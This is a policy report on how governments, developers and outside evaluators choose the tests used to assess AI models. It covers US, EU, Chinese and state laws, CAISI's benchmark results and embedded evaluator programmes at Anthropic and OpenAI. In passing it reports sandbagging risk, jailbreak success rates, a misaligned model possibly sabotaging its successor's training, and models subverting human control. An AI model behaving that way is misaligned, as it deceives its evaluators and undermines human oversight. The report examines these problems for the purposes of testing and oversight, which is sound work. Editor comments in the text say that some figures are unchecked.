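The US federal government can also ask for test results when it buys AI. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, sets the terms on which agencies may buy large language models. The memo, known as M-26-04, carries out President Trump's executive order on "woke AI" and requires the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. National security systems are exempt.

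Agencies must ask the vendor for a model, system or data card, an acceptable use policy, user guides and a channel for complaints. For some uses, they may decide they need more, such as the results and method of the vendor's own bias tests. The memo's example is a test with pairs of prompts on political topics. An evaluator might ask a model to argue for a policy and then against it, and check whether one answer is noticeably weaker.

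The vendor decides which pairs to use. If they all concern American party politics, the agency learns little about how the model handles, say, a territorial dispute between two other countries. The memo doesn't require the vendor to run any new bias tests. Many agencies buy through resellers, who can pass on only what the developer chooses to share.

The agency keeps the final judgement. It must write the main requirements into the contract so that it can cancel if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026) applied the memo to that department's purchases in May 2026. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it.

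### The case for developer choice

Developers know their models and employ many of the people who can test them. Both state laws reflect this in their opening findings, which include the aim to "leverage industry expertise". Testing methods are also still changing. Samwald and colleagues call the search for the most effective ones "an evolving challenge" and encourage developers to use alternatives that work at least as well.

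Statutes change more slowly than AI models do. The RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after Hochul first signed it. METR estimated in 2026 that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 131 days, which is about sevenfold growth in a year. If the Act had named its tests in December 2025, some of them would probably have been too easy before anyone had to run them.

The developer can also test an unreleased version of the model with no safeguards, while the Code warns that giving evaluators deeper access can create security risks. The developer has usage records for the models it hosts and knows which products it plans to build. An outsider without that information has to guess at the deployment distribution.

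These are good reasons for the developer to run tests and share what it knows, but weaker reasons for letting it choose the test cases alone. A government institute could write prompts based on usage statistics from the developer, and the developer could run them on its own machines. The concern about speed is harder to address, because an outsider needs time to learn what a new model can do before writing a good test for it.

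### The case against

The obvious objection to these laws is that developers have a conflict of interest. In 2024 the California State Assembly's analysis of *SB 1047*, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, quoted AI company staff who warned of "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". This conflict can matter even if a developer doesn't cheat. In the worked example in the previous section, all three mixes of test cases were plausible, but only one led to a pass. A company choosing between several reasonable test suites, with a release date to meet, has a strong reason to judge the passing one the most reasonable.

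Results from different companies are also hard to compare. California's legislators complained that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient", and called for "standardized" reporting. But SB 53 standardises the report's headings, not the tests, so two companies can report results from different tests under the same heading.

Published evaluations show that even results on the same test may not be comparable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' reported evaluations with the EU Code. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes that cyber tests had flexible limits on how much text the model could produce, and that some results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

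Counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds is sensible for a dangerous capability, but it can raise the score a great deal. If a model solves a task in 20 per cent of independent attempts, its pass@5 rate is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. One company could publish 20 per cent and another 67 per cent for equally capable models. Anthropic disclosed the setting, so readers can allow for the difference. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require only summaries of the assessments and results, and don't specifically require a company to state how many attempts it counted.

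The laws also allow companies to stay silent about what they did not test. Under the EU Code, a developer must explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and be able to justify its choice of methods if the AI Office asks. The public sees at most a summary. In California and New York, the company summarises the assessments it carried out, but has no duty to list the ones it considered and dropped or to explain its choice of tests. A reader who finds no agent tasks in a system card can't tell whether the company thought the risk was low, found the tests too expensive or never considered them.

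New York's new office has the power to add publication requirements. It could close part of this gap by requiring companies to publish a list of the languages, tools and kinds of users that their tests left out. The list would take little effort to write, and the office could require it before there is agreement on a standard test.

<!-- Note for the editor: the remit asks for both cases to be tested on one or two recent system cards. No system card was among the sources, so this section relies on the Future of Life Institute's comparison and makes no claim about how any company explained its choice of suites. The remit also asks for quotations from the Commission's own copy of the Code. That file would not open, so the quotations come from a republished copy and need checking against the official text. -->

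## Tests chosen by regulators and government institutes

A government can choose the test cases itself instead of leaving the choice to developers. The EU, the United States and China have each taken over a different part of that choice.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tests | The Commission, or experts it appoints | Security agencies (hacking ability); a Commerce Department centre (its own evaluations) | Mostly the company, on topics and in numbers that the state sets |
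| What triggers them | Doubts about compliance, or a suspected systemic risk | A developer volunteers a model, or the centre picks one | Registration before public launch |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish anything | Nothing of the hacking test; reports from the centre | The rules, but not the companies' questions |
| What a bad result leads to | Possible fines; in urgent cases, a block on release | Early government access and, in practice, pressure over release | No registration, so no public launch |

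### The European Commission's own evaluations

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can now evaluate a general-purpose model itself, through its AI Office. It can do this when the information it has demanded from a developer isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel of independent scientific experts that advises the Office. Because the Commission tests a model only once it has doubts about it, a developer whose paperwork raises none may never face such a test.

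The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force in August, sets out the practical details. The Act mentions only access through an API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model) and "further appropriate" means, including source code. The regulation adds access to the model's weights and the computers it runs on, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. The Commission can ask for every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also set a minimum connection speed and make the developer switch off logging of the test.

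This access affects what a test can find. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), a submission from the Future of Life Institute, gives the example of METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing.

The Commission can appoint outside experts through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through ordinary procurement. It must consider any ownership, staff or resources the experts share with AI companies, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

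The regulation contains nothing about the content of the tests. It names no benchmark, language, threat scenario or pass mark. It requires only that the access be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and the Commission sets those objectives. The Commission therefore has at least as much freedom to choose the test distribution as developers have under the Code of Practice.

The Commission can fine a developer after a bad score only if it connects the result to a breach that the Act lists. The developer gets at least 21 days and 50 pages to answer the preliminary findings. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and apparent evidence of an infringement, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

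### What the Future of Life Institute asked for

Uuk's submission supported the access powers in the draft and made seven recommendations. The final regulation comes closest to meeting the one on experts. Uuk had objected that experts didn't have to declare conflicts of interest, and wanted the Commission to revoke an appointment if an expert's independence was compromised. The final regulation requires a declaration and allows dismissal, but it doesn't require the Commission to publish the declaration. It also doesn't stop an expert from taking a job at a company the month after evaluating its model, though Uuk had proposed a 12-month wait.

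Another recommendation was to give the Commission access to versions of the model without safeguards. The regulation doesn't mention these versions, although employee-level access would probably cover them.

The Commission did not adopt the other five:

- published summaries of findings, and a way for outsiders to submit evidence
- evaluation periods long enough for the model's complexity and risk
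- emergency measures that clearly cover models already on the market, and that remain available after proceedings open
- confidentiality for businesses that complain about a developer they depend on
- a procedure for imposing repeated penalty payments

The lack of a duty to publish matters most for the test distribution, because outsiders might never find out if the Commission tested a model only in English or only in chat. Adopting all seven recommendations would still have left the test content undecided, since none asked the Commission to commit to particular languages, tools or scenarios.

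### The American hacking test

In *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump directed the security agencies and the Treasury to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Trump also ordered the design of a voluntary framework under which developers can ask for that decision and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".

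The government thus uses the benchmark to choose which models to examine, not to judge whether a model is safe. The benchmark also covers only one kind of danger, so a model that was very good at helping people make a pathogen but mediocre at hacking would not meet the definition.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments that measure offensive ability before release. Only participating companies would get the details, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). The White House completed the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner,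 2026) listed basic unanswered questions, such as which models the framework covers.

Developers that saw the framework have an advantage over those that didn't, because a company that knows the threshold can plan a release around it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended a White House briefing in August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says the preview largely left out open-source developers.

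### Does the framework amount to licensing?

The order rules out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An article in Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created one anyway without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt.

Those who call it licensing point to two cases. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and released it widely only after the administration gave what Axios called a "green light". The Center for American Progress, in an analysis by Conner, who also wrote the list of open questions, concludes that the export controls are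 an implicit threat to any developer that declines to cooperate. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which usually disagrees with the Center for American Progress about regulation, also calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than formal licensing because companies have no clear way to dispute a decision.

Just Security's legal point doesn't settle the matter, because the government got Anthropic's models withdrawn through export controls, without needing a licensing power. Both episodes happened before the framework was finished, so they show that the government can hold up a release, but they don't show that the framework requires this whenever a model scores above the threshold. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether a high score has any fixed consequence.

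Some critics object that the order is too weak. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order's structure could support a workable system if it were mandatory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that voluntary testing could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are narrow, or the review is too short.

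### How a government centre measured DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, publishes some of its evaluations, so readers can check how its choice of tests affected the results. For example, CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the leading American models. By DeepSeek's own published results, the gap was about two months.

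CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. The table compares DeepSeek with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the models DeepSeek's own results suggested it had matched. For domains with several benchmarks, the table shows the average of CAISI's rounded scores.

| Domain | Number of benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 1 | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | 2 | 69.5% | 59% |
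| Abstract reasoning | 1 | 63% | 46% |
| Natural sciences | 2 | 81.5% | 82% |
| Mathematics | 3 | 93.7% | 96.3% |

If each domain counts equally, Opus leads by 70.7 per cent to 63.1. On mathematics and science alone, DeepSeek leads by 89.2 to 87.6. (CAISI's actual method is more sophisticated than an average. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, but it too gives the five domains equal weight.)

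Weighting domains equally gives abstract reasoning, which has one benchmark, as much weight as mathematics, which has three. DeepSeek did worst relative to Opus on abstract reasoning and best on mathematics, so weighting each benchmark equally would have narrowed the gap between the two models.

Two of the nine benchmarks were held out, meaning developers couldn't have trained on the tasks. These were PortBench, in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, and a restricted set of abstract puzzles, which a few third parties may have seen. Without these two, Opus's lead in the simple average falls from 7.7 points to 4.0.

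Public tests may overstate DeepSeek's ability because similar material got into its training, or the private tests may measure skills at which it is weaker. The results don't show which explanation is right. DeepSeek was also 14 points behind on the cyber benchmark, which CAISI described two months later as public, and this is some evidence against the first explanation.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, a precaution many developers don't take. This rules out picking the tests that made DeepSeek look worst, but it doesn't make the original selection neutral, because a suite built around American security interests will contain hacking tasks. The suite also has a gap in that none of its nine benchmarks compares performance across human languages.

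### A change of tests within two months

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, covers another Chinese model. Its capability results cover four domains instead of five, leaving out abstract reasoning. CAISI also added ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which models try to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. A model's overall standing could therefore differ between the two reports even if the model hadn't changed.

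The same assessment shows that a verdict on safeguards can depend on the form of the requests. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a private set of 30 hacking requests, each a single message with an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even with a publicly available jailbreak. CAISI also gave it ten ExploitBench tasks to carry out as an agent, with no malicious purpose stated, and it never refused. An institute that ran only the 30 chat requests could have reported that GLM-5.2 was fairly well protected against misuse for hacking.

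CAISI used another private set of questions for biology and found that GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models it tested. The set measures whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct, so a confident wrong answer about a pathogen would count against the model as much as an accurate one.

An earlier report was more openly political. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In a security test using a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The summary reports no equivalent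 test for the narratives of any other government.

That selection followed from the centre's instructions. The president's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and look for "malign foreign influence". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The jailbreak figures may be accurate, and a company choosing a model would want to know them. But the report covers what one government wanted to know about a rival's products, and is not a general assessment of the models.

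CAISI also chose the language of some tests. It reported that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was "highly censored in Chinese". This finding describes only what Chinese-speaking users would encounter.

### China's question bank

In China, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical document, TC260-003, set out how to test these services. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025. The figures here come from the 2024 document, and the new standard may differ in detail.

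The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as breaches of intellectual property | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Answers too inaccurate or unreliable for specialised services | 2 | 20 |

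For the assessment, the company or a firm it hires draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should answer. The 5 per cent limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses every question that is even slightly sensitive.

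The state thus fixes more of the test distribution than the EU or California does, but the company still writes the questions. The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company decides what the other 870 are about. It can also choose how hard the questions are for each risk.

Because the pass mark applies to the average, a model can fail badly on some risks and still pass. A risk with the minimum of 20 questions makes up only 1 per cent of a bank of 2,000. Suppose a model gave unacceptable answers to every question on nine such risks, including privacy, and answered everything else perfectly. Its true pass rate would be 91 per cent, and it would pass a random draw of 1,000 questions about 95 per cent of the time. It couldn't fail that many political risks and still pass, because each has a minimum of 50 questions, so three make up at least 7.5 per cent of the bank and five at least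 12.5 per cent.

Officials also run their own tests on the models. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that local offices of the Cyberspace Administration were asking models batches of questions as part of the review, many of them on politically sensitive subjects. A company can't write these questions or know them in advance, which partly offsets its control over its own question bank. Officials can also use them to reject a model for reasons that appear in no published standard.

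### Objections to state-chosen tests

Critics often object that governments lack the expertise. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained of "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work" and called the resulting approvals "almost vibes-based". Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

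CAISI's work suggests that the problem is hiring and money rather than anything inherent in government. Its staff built PortBench and a cyber benchmark of 285 challenges, and checked their setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on a science test. Khan was talking about decisions by officials elsewhere in the administration to hold back models. The EU can bring in outside experts, but the stricter its independence rules, the fewer people qualify. Uuk accepted this trade-off and suggested letting experts come directly from AI companies until August 2028.

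An institute that controls its own test suite can change it without waiting for a new law. Twenty-two days after GLM-5.2 came out, CAISI published its assessment of the model, with a cyber benchmark that it hadn't used in May. Its mathematics tests look due for replacement, since all four models in the DeepSeek comparison scored at least 90 per cent on every one. But frequent changes make it harder to compare this year's verdict with last year's.

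Choosing test content for political reasons is a more serious problem, because better staff and faster updates would not fix it. China's rules guarantee more questions on political risks than on privacy, and CAISI tested for one foreign party's propaganda. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly require particular content from a model as a condition of release. CAISI's independence is also in doubt. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

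Companies' tests aren't neutral either, as DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks showed, but a company can't stop its competitors from releasing their models. According to Rozenshtein, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but only with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A published list of domains and weights, fixed before testing begins, would provide some of that protection. CAISI's advance commitment to its benchmarks is a small example.

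Secrecy is harder to judge because some of it is useful. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, developers could train on them and criminals could learn from them. Those reasons don't justify keeping the rest of the framework secret. The government could still publish which kinds of risk it tests, what a developer must submit, who decides and what follows from a high score. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the country "can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, as Forlini reported. The existing agreements between CAISI and developers are also hard to follow. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the page describing them then disappeared from its website, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

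A government's test can also be too narrow. Hatheway argues that American testing concentrates on national security and neglects concerns such as privacy and the reliability of information. The AI Now Institute has published a similar criticism of the federal framework, saying that what has leaked doesn't seem to address many of the core safety concerns. A security agency can reasonably use a narrow test, but the test becomes misleading if people treat a model that passes it as generally safe.

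### Which tests should the state write?

These objections don't apply equally to every test. The memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, including researchers at Oxford, suggests deciding who writes each test case by case. It distinguishes four arrangements: a government institute writes the test alone, the institute writes it with contractors, the institute funds outsiders to write it independently, or the AI company writes it.

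Their method has two steps. The first is to find out who could write the test, which depends on the expertise it needs, whether it uses classified information, how much access to the model it requires and what it costs. The second is to choose among the capable candidates by asking who would be fastest and whose interests fit the public's. If the most capable candidate is a company with a conflict of interest, letting it write the test is safer when a public body could easily spot the test's flaws.

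Thurnherr and colleagues apply this to three cases, including two about biological weapons. A test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, run with deep access to the model's inner workings, may need classified information, so a government institute should write it. Studies of whether a model helps people make biological weapons with unclassified knowledge mostly need specialists, so governments should fund several outside groups to design them, and perhaps also require companies to design some.

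The third case is a test of cyber misuse through ordinary access to the model. The memo recommends the same mixture of funded outsiders and companies here, because many people outside government know about hacking and much of the necessary information isn't secret. The United States has done nearly the opposite and created a classified government benchmark for hacking ability.

The two positions are closer than they look. Models have become much better at hacking, and a benchmark that included unpatched flaws in real systems would be too dangerous to publish. That justifies classifying part of the test but not all of it, since a public benchmark such as ExploitBench can already measure how well models exploit flaws that developers have fixed. Running both would also provide a check on the classified test. If the NSA put a model below its threshold while the model did exceptionally well on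 the public tests, the agency would need to explain the discrepancy.

The memo's criteria are more useful for deciding who should write a test than for deciding what it should contain. Under them, the most sensitive bioweapons tests would go to a government institute, which would still have to choose the languages, the attacker's skill and the weight of each scenario. Thurnherr and colleagues treat turning a risk into specific questions as part of developing an evaluation, so whoever develops the evaluation also makes those choices.

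<!-- Note for the editor: no page on China's standard was among the sources. The subsection "China's question bank", the China column in the opening table and the later remark about China's political risks rest on general knowledge of TC260-003 (2024) and of a Financial Times report from the same year. Check all of these figures against the text of GB/T 45654-2025 before publication. The remit also asks what tests the AI Office has commissioned or run. No page covered this, so the section makes no claim about it. -->

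## Outside evaluators and auditors: who sets their scope

A company can hire an independent organisation to test its model and still largely determine the test. Before testing starts, they have to agree which risks the evaluator will examine, which versions of the model it will get and how long it will have. The company controls the model, so it can usually refuse terms it doesn't like. An evaluator may be free to write every prompt, but only for one risk, on one version, in the last few weeks before release.

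### Testing a model and auditing a company

An outside evaluator runs its own tests on a model. An auditor checks whether a company followed stated rules, which in AI the company has often written itself.

Suppose a hypothetical company's framework commits it to ask each new model 500 questions about biological weapons, in English, and to delay the release if the model answers more than 5 per cent of them. An auditor would check that the company asked the questions, counted the answers correctly and respected the limit. If it did, the company would pass the audit even if the model freely answers the same questions in Hindi. An evaluator who can translate the questions could discover that, but would need access to the company's records to notice if the company had ignored its own limit.

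Audits can still affect which tests a company runs. A company that has promised to test in ten languages will find it harder to drop nine of them if an auditor checks every year. But a company that expects to be audited may also promise less testing in the first place.

### Outside testing under the EU Code

Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. Developers are exempt if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call. A developer that uses the second exemption must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

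Few organisations can test for risks such as loss of control, so the second exemption is reasonable. But the developer sets some of the conditions that might deter an evaluator, such as the dates, the fee and the confidentiality terms.

The Code treats evaluators as independent if they don't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and if the developer doesn't control their conclusions. The developer can still choose and pay them. Evaluators also need relevant expertise and must follow security and confidentiality rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary.

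In return, the developer owes the evaluators four things:

- **Access**, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards
- **Information**, such as earlier test results
- **Time** to design, run and analyse the tests, for which the Code gives 20 business days as an example
- **Resources**, such as computing power and engineering support

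A four-week limit gives evaluators enough time to run an existing suite and look into some odd results, but probably not enough to write agent tasks from scratch or have native speakers write and check prompts in ten languages. Evaluators will tend to use the tests they already have, so any coverage gap in those tests will recur across evaluations.

Appendix 3.5 leaves open who chooses the test cases. The developer identifies the risks, appoints the evaluator and negotiates the contract. A confident evaluator could insist on using its own tests, but a developer could also hire a firm to rerun the developer's suite and argue that this meets the requirement. When the Commission appoints experts for its own evaluations, however, the Commission sets the objectives.

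### Annual audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires them to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

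Under Illinois's SB 315, as under California's SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework, which must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models. The bill sets rules on the auditor's access and publishing the audit results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

A compliance audit can show whether a company ran the tests it promised, but not easily whether it should have promised better ones. If the framework commits the company to particular benchmarks, the auditor has a clear standard to check against, though it is one the company chose.

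A vaguer commitment could give the auditor more influence. Suppose the framework promises tests with "external validity", but the company has tested a model only in chat when people mostly use it as an agent. An assertive auditor could conclude that the company broke its promise, though the risk that the company might hire someone else next year could discourage that finding.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects more broadly that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies do report alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them.

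Auditors can still do useful work on simpler questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it listed.

### Verification organisations and registered auditors in California

California took a different approach in September 2026, with two laws that regulate the outsiders but don't require any developer to hire one.

SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations". By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set out how organisations can apply and what they need to qualify. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use. So the verifier, not the developer, proposes the tests, and the state can consider them when deciding whether to approve the verifier.

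No one has to use these organisations. The Office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as a "voluntary flexible framework". If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the developer's audit under a recognised standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence, which is one incentive to take part.

The company being assessed can pay the verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a pass, but the company can still look for the verifier whose tests best suit its model. If three verifiers use different but equally defensible test suites, and a borderline model has an independent 50 per cent chance of passing each one, it has an 87.5 per cent chance of passing at least one. SB 813 doesn't require the company to disclose assessments that went badly.

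The agency can limit this by refusing to approve weak methods or suspending verifiers that don't meet appropriate standards. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the subject well, but their employers have an interest in the standards.

The companion law, AB 1405, covers auditors who check the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit in California without registering with the agency. Registration isn't an endorsement, and the law doesn't give auditors the right to choose tests for the model.

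Its independence rules are fairly detailed. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not:

- audit systems or controls that they materially helped to design or operate
- assign someone who held a relevant position at the company in the previous 12 months
- let the people working on an audit negotiate for a job with the company while it is under way

An earlier version of the bill would have stopped auditors from taking a job at the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law lets them take one as soon as they finish.

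The auditor's report must list the limits of the audit, including gaps in access and anything "within the scope of the audit" that the auditor didn't assess. An auditor who planned to examine tests in five languages but examined only two would therefore have to list the other three. But if the company and the auditor agreed from the start to look only at English, the report doesn't have to mention other languages, because they were outside the scope. The law requires the auditor to give the report to the company, but doesn't require anyone to publish it.

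| Scheme | Who chooses the tests | Who hires and pays | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Not settled; developer and evaluator negotiate | Developer | Already applies to signatories |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer, in its framework; the auditor checks compliance | Developer | Audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Verifier proposes methods; the state approves the verifier | Company being assessed may pay; use is voluntary | Criteria due by January 2028 |
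| California AB 1405 | No power over model tests; the auditor checks internal controls | Usually the company being audited | Registration compulsory from January 2029 |

### What outside evaluators could see in 2025

When a law leaves the scope of an evaluation to a contract, the evaluator's bargaining position matters. Until recently that position was weak, and companies often gave outside evaluators limited access, which made the tests less rigorous.

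In 2025, for example, METR evaluated OpenAI's o3 model. Future of Life Institute (2025) published a survey response in which OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. But METR, besides warning about sandbagging, said that it had done its evaluation in a relatively short time with only simple scaffolds, and that more elicitation would probably have produced higher scores.

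In an account of its external testing, OpenAI described open-ended work in which outside teams applied "their own methods" to a particular capability. For GPT-5, the subjects included long autonomous tasks, deception and hacking. OpenAI coordinated the set of assessments, so it had a large say in which subjects outsiders covered, even where it had no say in the individual prompts.

Companies could also review what evaluators wrote. Later in 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing its open-weight gpt-oss models. Before publication, OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between an early draft of its paper and the final version, because it considered the draft confidential. METR (2025) disclosed the edit and said its conclusions hadn't changed. Readers could judge this small intervention only because METR was able to mention it.

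Some organisations concluded that they needed to work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version come too late for some risks. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do harm in that period, for instance by sabotaging its successor's training. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't examine by sending prompts to the model.

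### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its findings and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories it set in advance, but it also decides whether information belongs in one of them.

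Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as a way for outsiders to judge evidence that the company can't make public, because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

Within three weeks, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed both the value and the limits of this arrangement. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

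Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence, and METR said that a lot of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers do at least know how much is missing. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the redactions mattered to its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The two assessments covered different subjects, though, and details of how a company speeds up its own research are probably more valuable to competitors.

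### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a narrower assignment than METR has at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) |
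| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

The METR assignment shows how a company and an evaluator can divide the choice of tests. OpenAI's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let METR set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments, but only "within the selected run". METR is also supposed to look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests may have missed. METR's freedom wouldn't help it find a serious problem that arose in a different training run.

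Transluce's assignment bears most directly on the test distribution, because Transluce can ask whether OpenAI's test suites cover the right behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will study how well the evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). The pilot lasts six weeks and covers only the evaluations that OpenAI runs after the main stage of training. Even so, it involves an outsider who can publicly criticise the choice of tests, which a compliance audit does not examine.

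Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and describes them as essential to the agreement.

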